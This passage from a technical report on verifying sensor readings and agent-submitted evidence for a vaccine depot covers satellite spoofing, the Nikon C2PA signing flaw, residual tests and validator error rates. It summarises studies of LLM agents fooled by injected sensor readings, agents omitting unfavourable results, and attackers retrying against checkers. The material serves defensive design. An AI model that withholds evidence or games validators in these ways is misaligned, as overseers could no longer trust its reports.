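| Calibration record | Hash of the certificate from March | Applying corrections and noticing overdue calibration |
| Firmware | Version and hash | Finding affected readings after someone discovers a bug |
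| Status | Battery normal, probe connected | Rejecting readings that the logger itself marks as doubtful |

Some of these fields depend on what a person entered. If a technician moves logger 7 to another room and forgets to update its settings, it will keep signing readings labeled "cold room B". The calibration certificate describes the logger on the day of the test. If the test in March found an error of 0.1 °C and the next test finds an error of 4 °C, the depot knows that the logger drifted but not when, so it has to recheck every batch since March.

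### Galileo: authentic messages and false positions

A logger in a refrigerated truck could measure its location and time with a satellite navigation receiver. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) that lets receivers check where Galileo's messages come from. It became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Since December 2025, the tachographs that record driving times in all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have had to be able to use OSNMA.

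OSNMA has to authenticate a broadcast to anyone who listens, so it can't rely on a secret key in each receiver. It uses delayed keys instead:

1. A satellite sends its navigation message with an authentication code made with a key that is still secret.
2. After a delay, the satellite broadcasts the key.
3. The receiver checks that the key belongs to a chain in which hashing a newer key yields an older one. The start of the chain traces back to a public key that the receiver already has.
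4. The receiver uses the key to check the code on the stored message.

A forger can't make a valid code until the key is released, and the receiver rejects messages that arrive after that. This works only if the receiver knows roughly what time it is. IALA, the international organization for marine aids to navigation, says the receiver needs a trusted time source accurate to within five minutes at start-up.

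OSNMA establishes that a message came from Galileo and that nobody changed it. But the receiver's position also depends on when each message arrives. The receiver calculates its distance from at least four satellites using the travel times of their signals, and a delay of one microsecond makes a satellite seem about 300 metres farther away. Someone who rebroadcasts genuine messages with altered timing can therefore produce a false position without breaking any cryptography. Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptography Is Not Enough*, moved the calculated position of test receivers by up to 4,000 kilometres this way. They used ordinary signals, because commercial receivers could not yet check the codes, and assumed the receiver had no other defence against false signals.

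The operators acknowledge this limit. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) states that OSNMA authenticates data but not "ranging", the measurement of distance to the satellites, and doesn't guarantee that a calculated position is authentic. It also prohibits using OSNMA where people could be endangered, unless an approved system complements it, so a depot should not rely on OSNMA alone for a vaccine's safety. Fernandez Hernandez (2025) likewise notes in the presentation *Galileo OSNMA* that a position calculated from authentic data can be false, but adds that OSNMA combined with other checks in the receiver is very hard to deceive.

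A second service is meant to authenticate ranging too. It relies on encrypting one of the satellites' signals, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. Internal tests began on 3 December 2025, and the plan was to encrypt that signal on nearly all Galileo satellites during 2026. In July 2026, the Centre still described the service as a future development.

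### Nikon: a genuine camera that signed other people's images

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed records of where an image or other media file came from. A camera that follows the standard signs each photograph along with details about it. According to Nikon's manual, these include the camera, the date and time, and the photographer. A photograph is a sensor reading with millions of values, so it raises the same problems as the logger's reading of 5.1 °C.

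Nikon (2025) announced this function for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could sign a photograph that included an image taken on a camera without the function. The photographer Adam Horshack had found the flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure feature. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported that Nikon suspended the service on 5 September. Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

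Later that month, Nikon told its customers by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces the email, which warned that the credentials already attached to photographs "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

The error in this case came just before signing, when the camera treated image data from elsewhere as its own. Nobody had stolen a key or altered the firmware. Remote attestation would have passed, because the camera was running the software Nikon had released. A logger would have the same flaw if it could import readings from another logger and sign them with its own key.

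Honest photographers also lost their credentials, because the signatures on genuine and false images were equally valid. If a thief copies a key on a known date, independent timestamps can show that earlier records were signed before the theft. Timestamps could not help here because the flaw had existed since the launch. If the depot's logger had such a flaw, all its signed readings would be doubtful, and the depot would need other evidence of Saturday's temperature.

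Revocation also works only if verifiers check for it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that online validators kept passing the affected images after the revocation, and that cameras that had not synchronized with Nikon's service could keep signing. Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reported that standard validation did not check whether a camera's certificate was still valid. The depot's router should check a logger's revocation status each time it relies on a reading, and refuse the reading if the check fails.

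### Comparing a reading with what the room should do

The router has to check the value itself to catch a wrong measurement. A range check based on physical limits catches the crudest faults, such as a reading of 60 °C in a cold room. A limit on the rate of change catches some wrong readings within that range, though not those caused by slow drift. For example, if the room can't warm by more than 0.2 °C a minute with its door shut, a jump from 5.1 to 7.5 °C in one minute means the probe is faulty, someone has moved it, or the door is open.

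A residual test compares each reading *y* with the value *ŷ* that a model predicts. The difference, *r* = *y* − *ŷ*, is the residual. The test raises an alarm if

|*r* − *μ*| > *kσ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the residuals during fault-free operation, and *k* sets the threshold. A common choice is *k* = 3.

Suppose that each hour the cold room gains a tenth of the difference between the outside temperature *O* and its own temperature *T*, and that the cooling unit removes 3 °C if it runs for the whole hour. If it runs for a share *u* of the hour, the predicted temperature is

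*ŷ* = *T* + 0.1(*O* − *T*) − 3*u*.

If the previous reading was 5.0 °C, the outside temperature is 20 °C and the unit runs half the time, the predicted reading is 5.0 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 5.0 °C. A new reading of 5.1 °C gives a residual of 0.1 °C. If *μ* is 0 and *σ* is 0.2 °C, the threshold is 0.6 °C, so the reading passes.

A larger *k* causes fewer false alarms but misses more faults. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, about one good reading in 370 has a residual larger than three standard deviations, so with *k* = 3 an hourly logger raises a false alarm about every 15 days. With *k* = 4, it raises one less than once a year, but the threshold rises to 0.8 °C.

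A test of single readings can miss a large drift. For example, the logger reports 5.1 °C when the air is at a steady 9.1 °C. At 9.1 °C, the room gains 1.09 °C an hour, and the cooling unit removes the same amount. The model starts from the false reading of 5.1 °C, at which the room would gain 1.49 °C an hour, so it predicts 5.1 + 1.49 − 1.09 = 5.5 °C. The residual is only −0.4 °C, so the reading passes even though it is 4 °C too low.

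Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel out but drift does not. If the hourly errors are independent, the average of 24 residuals has a standard deviation of 0.2/√24, or about 0.04 °C. The threshold for the average is then about ±0.12 °C, and −0.4 °C is well outside it. The router could also calculate, without using the logger, the temperature at which the room would gain the 1.09 °C an hour that the unit removes. Solving 0.1(20 − *T*) = 1.09 gives 9.1 °C. Both methods depend on an accurate model and correct data from the cooling unit.

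In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) used limits of this kind for a simulated chemical reactor. They calculated three-sigma limits for temperature, flows, rates of change and residuals from fault-free operation. Ordinary software checks the values against these limits, and language models only plan the response to a fault.

A residual alarm doesn't show which source is wrong. The logger may have failed, or the room may be warming up while the cooling unit reports that it is running. The depot needs another measurement to tell these cases apart.

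### Three loggers, one of them at 11.8 °C

Suppose three loggers in the room report 5.1, 5.3 and 11.8 °C, and each is accurate to 0.5 °C. Averaging gives 7.4 °C, a value that none of them supports. A method by the computer scientist Keith Marzullo treats each reading as an interval that contains the true value if the logger works:

- 5.1 °C becomes 4.6 to 5.6 °C;
- 5.3 °C becomes 4.8 to 5.8 °C;
- 11.8 °C becomes 11.3 to 12.3 °C.

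If at most one logger is faulty, at least two intervals contain the true temperature. The method returns the range from the lowest to the highest value that lies in at least two intervals.

| Temperature | Intervals that contain it |
|---|---|
| 4.6 to 4.8 °C | First only |
| 4.8 to 5.6 °C | First and second |
| 5.6 to 5.8 °C | Second only |
| 11.3 to 12.3 °C | Third only |

The result is 4.8 to 5.6 °C, and the third logger must be the faulty one. If the readings were 5.1, 7.0 and 11.8 °C, no two intervals would overlap, and the router could detect that at least two loggers were wrong.

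Now suppose all three loggers work correctly, but the first two sit beside the same cold vent and the third is across the room, next to the vials. The air is about 5.2 °C at the vent and 11.8 °C around the vials. Marzullo's method assumes that all three loggers measure the same temperature, so it still returns 4.8 to 5.6 °C and discards the third reading, the only one that describes the batch.

Two of the three readings are wrong about how warm the vials are, so the assumption that at most one is faulty is false. If the router allows for two faulty readings, a value needs to lie in only one interval, and the resulting range is 4.6 to 12.3 °C. That range is correct but can't justify a release.

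More loggers at the vent would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The depot should first measure how temperature varies across the room, then place loggers at its warmest and coldest points and among the vials. When judging safety, it should not dismiss one logger's out-of-range reading because two others are in range. The batch has to stay in range everywhere, so a single reading of 11.8 °C is reason to hold it until someone finds the cause.

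### How agents handle false or faulty sensor data

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, lists sensor malfunction and drift among the causes of agents' errors. But few studies have tested language-model agents on faulty sensor data, and most of those used simulations. Agents often accept wrong results from other tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), for example, 14 models adopted an average of 68.0% of corrupted web search results.

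Vyas and colleagues included a sensor fault in a simulated plant that mixes liquids. GPT-4.1-mini brought the plant back to normal operation in all ten runs, and GPT-4o-mini did so in six. GPT-4o-mini often rerouted the liquid when the normal route still worked. The monitoring software had already identified the fault, so the test shows how well the agents responded to a known fault but not whether they would have noticed it.

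*RIPA* (2026) tested robots with fabricated readings from a range sensor, which measures the distance to obstacles. Ordinary software turned the readings into a description of the surroundings and put it into the model's instructions. Resistance to the paper's attacks did not depend on model size. A model with 70 billion parameters failed against every variant, while one with 8 billion resisted only one. The description came from trusted software, so the model had little basis for rejecting it. Signed readings would help if the attacker lacked the sensor's key.

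A more capable model may not help if the data is bad. *Alpha* (2026) compared a language-model agent with a fixed program in 150 simulated episodes of a robot arm handling objects. The faults included stale sensor data and a weakened grip. The paper concludes that physical failures dominated regardless of which of the two did the planning.

Agents can also disregard correct sensor readings. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) gave four models of 4 to 35 billion parameters correct sensor data and a user's false claim. In one example, a smartwatch's motion data indicates walking, but the user writes that they are sitting at a desk. When the task was to recognize an activity from numerical data, the models sided with the user in 88.8% to 100% of cases. Adjusting the models' internal activity raised accuracy from at most 1.6% to between 21.9%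 and 27.5%, about what guessing among the four possible answers would achieve.

The effect was weaker when the sensor data was easier to interpret, and "11.8 °C" is much easier to interpret than a list of acceleration values. Still, a technician's note that the room was fine all weekend might sway the release agent more than it should. The router can avoid this by comparing the readings with the 8 °C limit in code and holding the batch if any exceed it, regardless of the note.

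The depot's hardest case is a plausible reading from a drifting sensor, which is also the case with the least evidence. *SmartBench* (2026) tested models on 4,400 normal and abnormal smart-home device states and found the models unreliable at spotting the abnormal ones. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano on faults in a simulated heating and cooling system, but left telling real faults from sensor drift to future work.

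*Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) cites a laboratory experiment in which an agent overlooked how a small leftover calibration error affected its next measurement. It gives three reasons agents miss such conditions: the evidence may be indirect, the instrument may not provide the necessary information, or the agent may not consider the right explanation. A better model could help with the first and third problems, but it could not supply information missing from the instrument's output.

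## How much does a passed check tell when the checker makes mistakes?

Citation checkers, entailment models and residual tests all make mistakes. A validator's false acceptance rate is the share of bad artifacts that it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of good artifacts that it refuses.

Rigid formats are a common cause of false rejections. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the example of a program that scores arithmetic answers by looking for the words "The answer is" followed by a number. If a model words a correct answer differently, the program marks it wrong.

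### What a pass and a flag mean

Suppose a checker receives 10,000 citations, of which 100 are invented. It accepts 10% of the invented ones, which is its false acceptance rate, and flags 5% of the genuine ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags (15.4%) are correct, but a pass lowers the chance that a citation is invented from one in 100 to about one in 940.

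Now suppose that half of the citations are invented. The same checker flags 4,500 invented and 250 genuine citations, so 94.7% of its flags are right. But it also passes 500 invented and 4,750 genuine citations, so 9.5% of its passes are wrong.

Bayes' rule gives these results directly. If *π* is the share of invented citations, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, then

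P(invented | flag) = (1 − *a*)*π* / [(1 − *a*)*π* + *r*(1 − *π*)]

P(invented | pass) = *aπ* / [*aπ* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *π*)].

A flag multiplies the odds that a citation is invented by (1 − *a*)/*r*, which is 18 here, and a pass divides them by (1 − *r*)/*a*, which is 9.5. A designer who has measured a validator's error rates can use such ratios in an update rule instead of an arbitrary factor like the four in Alqithami's example.

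Kim and colleagues applied the same formula to the citation checkers in HALLMARK. If 2% of references were invented, 10.7% of Claude Opus 4.7's flags would be right, and if 30% were invented, 71.6% would be. A low false alarm rate isn't enough to make a checker's flags reliable. The simple DOI lookup had the lowest rate, but it missed so many faulty references that only 9.4% of its flags would be right if 2% of references were invented.

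The depot therefore needs an estimate of how often its own agent invents citations. Without one, it can repeat the calculation for several values of *π* and see whether the decision changes.

### Ten attempts at the same check

A validator with a false acceptance rate of 10% rejects a bad artifact nine times out of ten. If the sender makes ten independent attempts, all ten fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so at least one bad artifact gets through with probability 65%. With 22 attempts, that probability rises to 90%.

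Attempts are often not independent. If the validator is deterministic, resubmitting the same file gives the same result. A language model judging the same text twice may give different answers, but it tends to repeat its mistakes, so the chance that at least one of ten identical submissions passes is between 10% and 65%. A sender that changes the artifact after each refusal may raise that chance above 65%, especially if the router reports how close the last attempt came to the threshold.

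The router can limit the number of attempts. It should count them per claim, not per sender, because several agents could otherwise split the attempts among themselves. With a limit of three, a bad artifact has a 27% chance of getting through. If false rejections are also independent, a good artifact that the validator refuses 5% of the time fails all three attempts only once in 8,000 cases, so the limit rarely blocks honest senders. To allow ten attempts and still keep a bad artifact's overall chance of acceptance below 10%, the depot would need a validator with a false acceptance rate of about 1%.

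The number of times a checker rejects a model's attempts before passing one is also evidence about whether the pass is correct. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts re-examine mathematics solutions that an automatic verifier had passed. They grouped the problems by how many attempts a model had needed.

| Attempts needed | False passes, according to human experts | False passes, according to Qwen2.5-72B |
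|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 6.7% |
| 3 to 4 | 35% | 9.5% |
| 5 to 8 | 49% | 12.6% |

Repeated failure suggests that the problem is hard for the model and that most of its attempts are therefore wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct solution and 10% of the wrong ones. If half of all attempts at a problem pass, 11% of the passes are false. If only one attempt in eight passes, 78% of the passes are false. The depot's router should therefore record the rejected attempts next to the accepted artifact. The last column also shows that a language model is a poor substitute for the experts, since Qwen2.5-72B found only about a quarter of the false passes the experts found.

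### Choosing an answer with an imperfect verifier

Honest systems also make repeated attempts. Many generate several candidate answers and submit one that a verifier accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for how often this works. If each attempt is correct with probability *p*, the verifier accepts an attempt with probability

*s* = (1 − *r*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*).

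If the system makes *N* independent attempts and submits a randomly chosen accepted one, the submitted answer is correct with probability

[(1 − *r*)*p* / *s*] × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*].

The second bracketed term is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The first is the share of accepted answers that are correct. This share doesn't depend on *N*, so more attempts can't raise the success rate above it.

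For example, let *p* be 20%, with the same error rates as before (*a* = 10%, *r* = 5%).

| Attempts | At least one is correct | System submits a correct answer | System submits a wrong answer | System submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 19% | 8% | 73% |
| 10 | 89% | 67% | 28% | 4% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 70% | 30% | Nearly 0% |

The extra attempts produce more correct answers but also more wrong ones. In this example, they stop being worthwhile once the harm from a wrong answer is about 2.4 times the benefit of a correct one.

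Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that a verifier that accepts wrong answers limits what repeated attempts can achieve. On programming tasks, they used the usual tests as the verifier and a much larger set to determine which programs were correct. When they penalized wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and could be zero for weak models, even though they assumed no computing costs. Many studies of repeated sampling still assumed an accurate verifier, and in 2025 *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* identified only a few that did not.

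Iyengar tested the formula on published outputs from 26 models and 175 agent systems. On a set of mathematics problems, a small model found the correct answer at least once for 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%. On software repairs, when the agent had only one attempt, a strict verifier reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct repairs and there was no second candidate. This measure counts a rejection the same as a wrong repair. The depot might accept such a loss, because holding a good batch is much less serious than releasing a spoiled one.

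Iyengar also built a planner that estimates the error rates from a small labelled sample, then chooses how many attempts to make and how strict the check should be. Its best versions fell 0.02 to 0.65 percentage points short of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

### Genuine evidence, misleading selection

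A validator can examine only the artifacts it receives. Suppose the agent queries the database separately for each day of the week and leaves out Saturday's result, which shows an excursion. The six results it submits show no excursions, and all are genuine, recent and about batch 118.

Evidence can also mislead even when nobody withholds any of it. Alqithami points out that messages between agents can influence search queries and tool inputs, and so determine which genuine artifacts the tools produce. If another agent suggests searching for "potency retained at 25 °C", the release agent will mostly find studies with favourable results.

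A supporting artifact is weaker evidence when the sender could choose it from several. Suppose ten independent studies have tested whether the vaccine tolerates 25 °C. Each has an 80% chance of a favourable result if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A favourable result from one study chosen at random multiplies the odds of tolerance by four. But a sender who can choose among all ten will almost certainly find a favourable result if the vaccine tolerates the heat, and has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding one if it doesn't. A favourable result chosen this way therefore multiplies the odds by only about 1.12 (1/0.89). A router that still multiplied them by four would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

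Alqithami suggests linking each artifact to the query that produced it and admitting it only if the agent followed a search policy fixed in advance. The policy could require searches for counter-evidence and a record of the required queries, their results and any omissions. Alqithami has neither implemented nor tested this. At the depot, the policy might require one query for all excursions since the batch arrived and one search for studies that report a loss of potency. The router should run both so the agent can't choose the wording.

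A designer who requires a search for counter-evidence has to anticipate what that evidence might look like. A search that finds nothing may have used the wrong terms or database.

A complete log of tool calls, like the one NabaOS keeps, would show the withheld result for Saturday but not a query the agent never made. Neither remedy would uncover an unfavourable study that the manufacturer never published.

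### How long does missed evidence delay a correction?

The router can also fail to recognize evidence it has received, for example because a check times out or the software can't read the record. Alqithami simulated a router that never accepted an invalid artifact but missed a valid one with probability *q* in each round. The valid artifact supported the correct answer and stayed available throughout.

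Let *W* be the expected number of rounds until the router recognizes the artifact. One round always passes, and with probability *q* the router is then back where it started, so *W* = 1 + *qW*. This gives

*W* = 1/(1 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.2, the wait averages 1.25 rounds. With *q* = 0.8, it averages five, but in about 11% of cases the router still hasn't recognized the artifact after ten rounds. Alqithami ran 2,000 trials for each of six values of *q* and stopped each trial after 30 rounds, a cutoff that hardly affects the averages. In the simulation, missed evidence delayed the correction but never caused a wrong change of answer.

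Real delays could be worse. If the router can't read a certain file format, it will miss the record every time, so the wait never ends. Evidence can also expire. If a freshness limit allows only two rounds and *q* is 0.8, the router never uses the artifact in 64% of cases.

The harm from a delay depends on which evidence the router misses. If it misses a record showing that the batch stayed in range, the batch waits longer than necessary. If it misses the record of Saturday's excursion and the current answer is "in range", the depot may release the batch before the correction arrives.

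Strict rules for combining evidence can have a similar effect. In another of Alqithami's simulations, agents received up to five records, each with a 20% chance of carrying the wrong label. When agents needed at least three records with the same label to update their answer, 91.5% of their final answers were correct. When they needed five, accuracy fell to 51.1%, because a single wrong label could block a correction.

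### Setting a threshold from the costs of both errors

Suppose that relying on an invented study costs the depot $1,000,000 on average, because it may release a spoiled batch, and refusing a genuine one costs $10,000 for a good batch that it discards. If the study is invented with probability *x*, accepting it has an expected cost of 1,000,000*x* and refusing it has an expected cost of 10,000(1 − *x*). Accepting is cheaper if

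*x* < 10,000 / (10,000 + 1,000,000),

which is about 1%.

The depot can also ask a pharmacist. Suppose this costs $2,000, including the delay, and the pharmacist always finds the right answer. Accepting is then the cheapest choice if *x* is below 0.2%, and refusing is the cheapest if *x* is above 80%. In between, the depot should ask. For the two sets of citations in the earlier example, this gives:

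| Share of citations invented | Checker's result | Probability that this one is invented | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Pass | 0.1% | Accept |
| 1% | Flag | 15.4% | Ask the pharmacist |
| 50% | Pass | 9.5% | Ask the pharmacist |
| 50% | Flag | 94.7% | Refuse |

The same pass is enough to accept the study in one case, but in the other a person needs to review it. If the validator returns a score, the depot can estimate *x* for each range of scores from labelled examples, then set the two cut-offs at 0.2% and 80%.

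*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies when a lightweight verifier is enough and when to use a more resource-intensive one. It sets a separate target for each type of error. How much accuracy the system gained for the resources it used depended mainly on how clearly the lightweight verifier's scores separated correct answers from wrong ones.

Letting a checker abstain helps only if its confidence tends to be low when it is wrong. When Kim and colleagues set aside the 10% of references on which each model had the lowest confidence, Claude Opus 4.7's false alarm rate fell from 15.4% to 9.8%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's barely changed, from 70.2% to 69.9%. Kim and colleagues also recommend publishing the share of cases a checker decides, since it could otherwise look accurate by abstaining on every difficult case.

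Reviewing the 585 flags in the first example at ten minutes each would take about 98 hours, most of it spent on genuine citations. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest a checker with few false alarms when invented references are rare and reviewers are scarce. They suggest one with a high detection rate when missing an invented reference would have serious consequences or when reviewers have time to filter the flags.

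### Testing a validator before it can block anything

*Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes SpecHarness, a system that turns an agent's written instructions into requirements and doesn't let the agent finish until validators confirm the mandatory ones. A validator qualifies to block the agent only if it can observe everything it needs, applies a fixed rule tied to the instructions, always gives the same result for the same state, and gives the expected result in every test case.

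The researchers ran 1,946 cases on 278 candidate validators for the tasks in SkillsBench, a benchmark of practical work such as producing files. The right-hand column shows how a depot could use the same kinds of case for a validator of temperature records.

| Kind of case | Cases | Example at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement is met | 556 | A full week of readings between 2 and 8 °C |
| A deliberate violation | 834 | The same week with one reading of 8.3 °C |
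| Malformed or missing input | 278 | A reading of "5,1" with no unit |
| A failure of the data source or the program | 278 | The database does not answer |

The validators gave the expected result in 1,929 cases, and 250 of the 278 validators qualified. Requirements without a qualified validator were only advisory. The researchers froze the validators before running the agents, so they couldn't adjust the validators to improve the results. If a validator breaks down during a run, it returns "error", which counts as neither a pass nor a failure.

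They also ran SpecHarness without this qualification step, using GPT-5.6 Sol on all 87 tasks. The system accepted one fewer run that failed the official tests (5.7% of runs, down from 6.9%), but five fewer runs passed those tests (79.3%, down from 85.1%). Of the 62 tasks that the agent had solved without SpecHarness, it solved 56 with unqualified validators and 60 with qualified ones. These differences amount to only a few runs, but untested validators seem mainly to block good work.

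Passing such a test does not establish a low error rate, because each candidate faced only three deliberate violations on average. A validator that wrongly accepts 20% of violations would still catch all three about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). To show with 95% confidence that the false acceptance rate is below 1%, the depot would need to test the validator on about 300 representative violations without a mistake. Li and colleagues exclude validator defects from their guarantees for SpecHarness.

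### When a measured error rate no longer holds

A validator's error rates depend on the kind of material it checks and on which model produced that material, and stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar found that 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed a fixed set of tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since a larger share of the passing programs from weaker models were wrong. Both findings can be true. Suppose all correct programs pass. If a weak model writes 10 correct programs and 90 wrong ones, and 2 of the wrong ones pass, then 2 of its 12 passes (17%) are false. If a strong model writes 90 correct programs and 10 wrong ones, and 3 of the wrong ones pass, then only 3 of its 93 passes (3%) are false, even though a much larger share of its wrong programs pass. A depot that switches to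 a better model should therefore remeasure both the model's accuracy and the validator's false acceptance rate.

The validator may change without notice. Kim and colleagues ran the same test on Claude Opus 4.7 in May and September 2026, with the same model name, prompt and settings. The model's false alarm rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, and its detection rate rose from 75.2% to 90.6%. Rewording the prompt changed models' false alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. The depot should repeat its qualification tests after any change it makes, and at regular intervals if another company runs the model.

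A checker's average error rate on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how it handles attacks, because attackers choose their inputs. A support rule may work on nearly all honest claims and still accept every claim worded to exploit it, as happened with the 16 claims in Hu and colleagues' test. An attacker needs only one kind of input that always passes, and against an attacker who has found one, the 65% probability for ten attempts is far too optimistic.

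To keep its estimates current, the depot should have a pharmacist review a random sample of passed artifacts as well as the flagged ones, because false acceptances are never flagged. Finding them takes many reviews when bad artifacts are rare. In the first example, a sample of 300 passed citations would contain an invented one only about a quarter of the time. The depot can learn more from fewer reviews by planting known errors among the real inputs, provided they resemble the errors its agents make.

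## When do several validators do better than one?

Under the *k*-of-*K* rule, as Alqithami defines it, a router admits an artifact once at least *k* of the *K* validators allowed to sign it have done so. Each signature must cover the whole artifact and the task it belongs to, and a validator that signs twice counts once. The router must verify the signatures itself, because an agent could falsely claim that enough validators approved.

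### How much protection a threshold gives

Suppose an attacker wants the router to admit a false record saying that batch 118 stayed in range. Assume the attacker cannot forge signatures and honest validators never sign this record. If the attacker controls at most *f* validators, any threshold above *f* keeps the record out.

The depot rarely knows *f*, but it may have an estimate of the probability *p* that an attacker controls any one validator. If these events are independent, the attacker controls a particular set of *j* validators and no others with probability *p*^*j*(1 − *p*)^(*K* − *j*). There are C(*K*, *j*) sets of that size, and the attacker needs at least *k* validators, so the probability of success is at most

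Σ C(*K*, *j*) *p*^*j*(1 − *p*)^(*K* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *K*.

With five validators, a threshold of three and *p* = 0.1, this gives

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.9%. The same sum applies to honest mistakes if each validator wrongly accepts the record with probability 0.1, independently of the others.

All five validators might also be deceived at once, for example if they all consult a database that lacks Saturday's readings. If the chance of this is 5%, the probability that the false record gets through becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00856, or about 5.8%. Alqithami's bound does not cover this case, because it assumes that honest validators are never deceived.

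The last column of the table shows that a stricter threshold rejects more good records. Its figures assume that each validator independently passes a good record with probability 0.9.

| Signatures required | False record admitted, independent failures | False record admitted, with a 5% shared failure | Good record admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 44% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 12.7% | Nearly 100% |
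| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 59% |

Requiring five signatures instead of three blocks 41% of good records and, in the shared failure case, lowers the risk only from 5.8% to 5.0%. To get below 5%, the depot has to make the shared failure less likely, for example by giving one validator data from a second logger.

A contract can set stricter conditions for raising confidence than for lowering it. The depot could therefore require three signatures for the claim "the batch stayed in range", but hold the batch if it receives one valid record of an excursion. However, an attacker who controlled one validator could then block every release.

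### Five records and 25 agents

Alqithami's simulation of agents that needed several matching records also tested shared errors. In each of 400 trials, 25 agents chose between two answers. Five started with one record each, all from different issuers, and the agents forwarded records to their neighbours for eight rounds. The simulation set the starting beliefs to favour the wrong answer, so only 25.8% of agents were right at first.

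Each of the five records had a label with a 20% chance of being wrong. In one version of the test, errors in the labels were independent, and in the other, a single random draw made all five labels right or all five wrong. An agent that used only the evidence multiplied its original odds on an answer by four for each record in favour of it and divided them by four for each record against it. The gated agents did the same only if at least *k* records had the same label and outnumbered the rest. Otherwise, they kept their current answer and became less confident.

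| Method | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 25.80% | 25.80% |
| Evidence alone | 91.53% | 84.00% |
| Gate, *k* = 1 | 91.53% | 84.00% |
| Gate, *k* = 3 | 91.53% | 84.00% |
| Gate, *k* = 5 | 51.05% | 83.99% |

When *k* = 5 and errors are independent, all five labels are right in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of trials. In nearly all the others, the labels conflict, so the agents keep their first answers, of which 25.8% are right. The resulting accuracy is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.258, or about 50%.

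With *k* = 3, the gate was no more accurate than the evidence alone at any error rate Alqithami tried. This follows from the design, because at least three of the five records always have the same label. Once all five have arrived, the gate permits the same update that an ungated agent would make. The gate also slowed the agents down, from an average of 1.57 rounds to reach a correct answer to 2.34 (counting agents that never reached one as taking eight rounds).

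When all five issuers made the same errors, their labels always matched, so even the strictest threshold let wrong labels through. Five matching records were no more likely to be right than one.

### How often do language models make the same mistake?

A depot might use language models from several companies as validators and hope that they make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept a false claim with probability

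*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

If two models each have an error rate of 10%, they both accept the same false claim 1% of the time when their errors are independent (*ρ* = 0) and 3.7% of the time when the correlation is 0.3. Choosing a more different pair, with a correlation of 0.2, lowers the 3.7% to 2.8%. Keeping the correlation at 0.3 but choosing models with error rates of 5% lowers the 3.7% to 1.7%.

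Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims. After they corrected for some models' tendency to say yes, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average. Up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

Pairing models from different families helped little. The test used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answer. With one kind of probe, errors were less correlated across families (0.26) than within them (0.36), but the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

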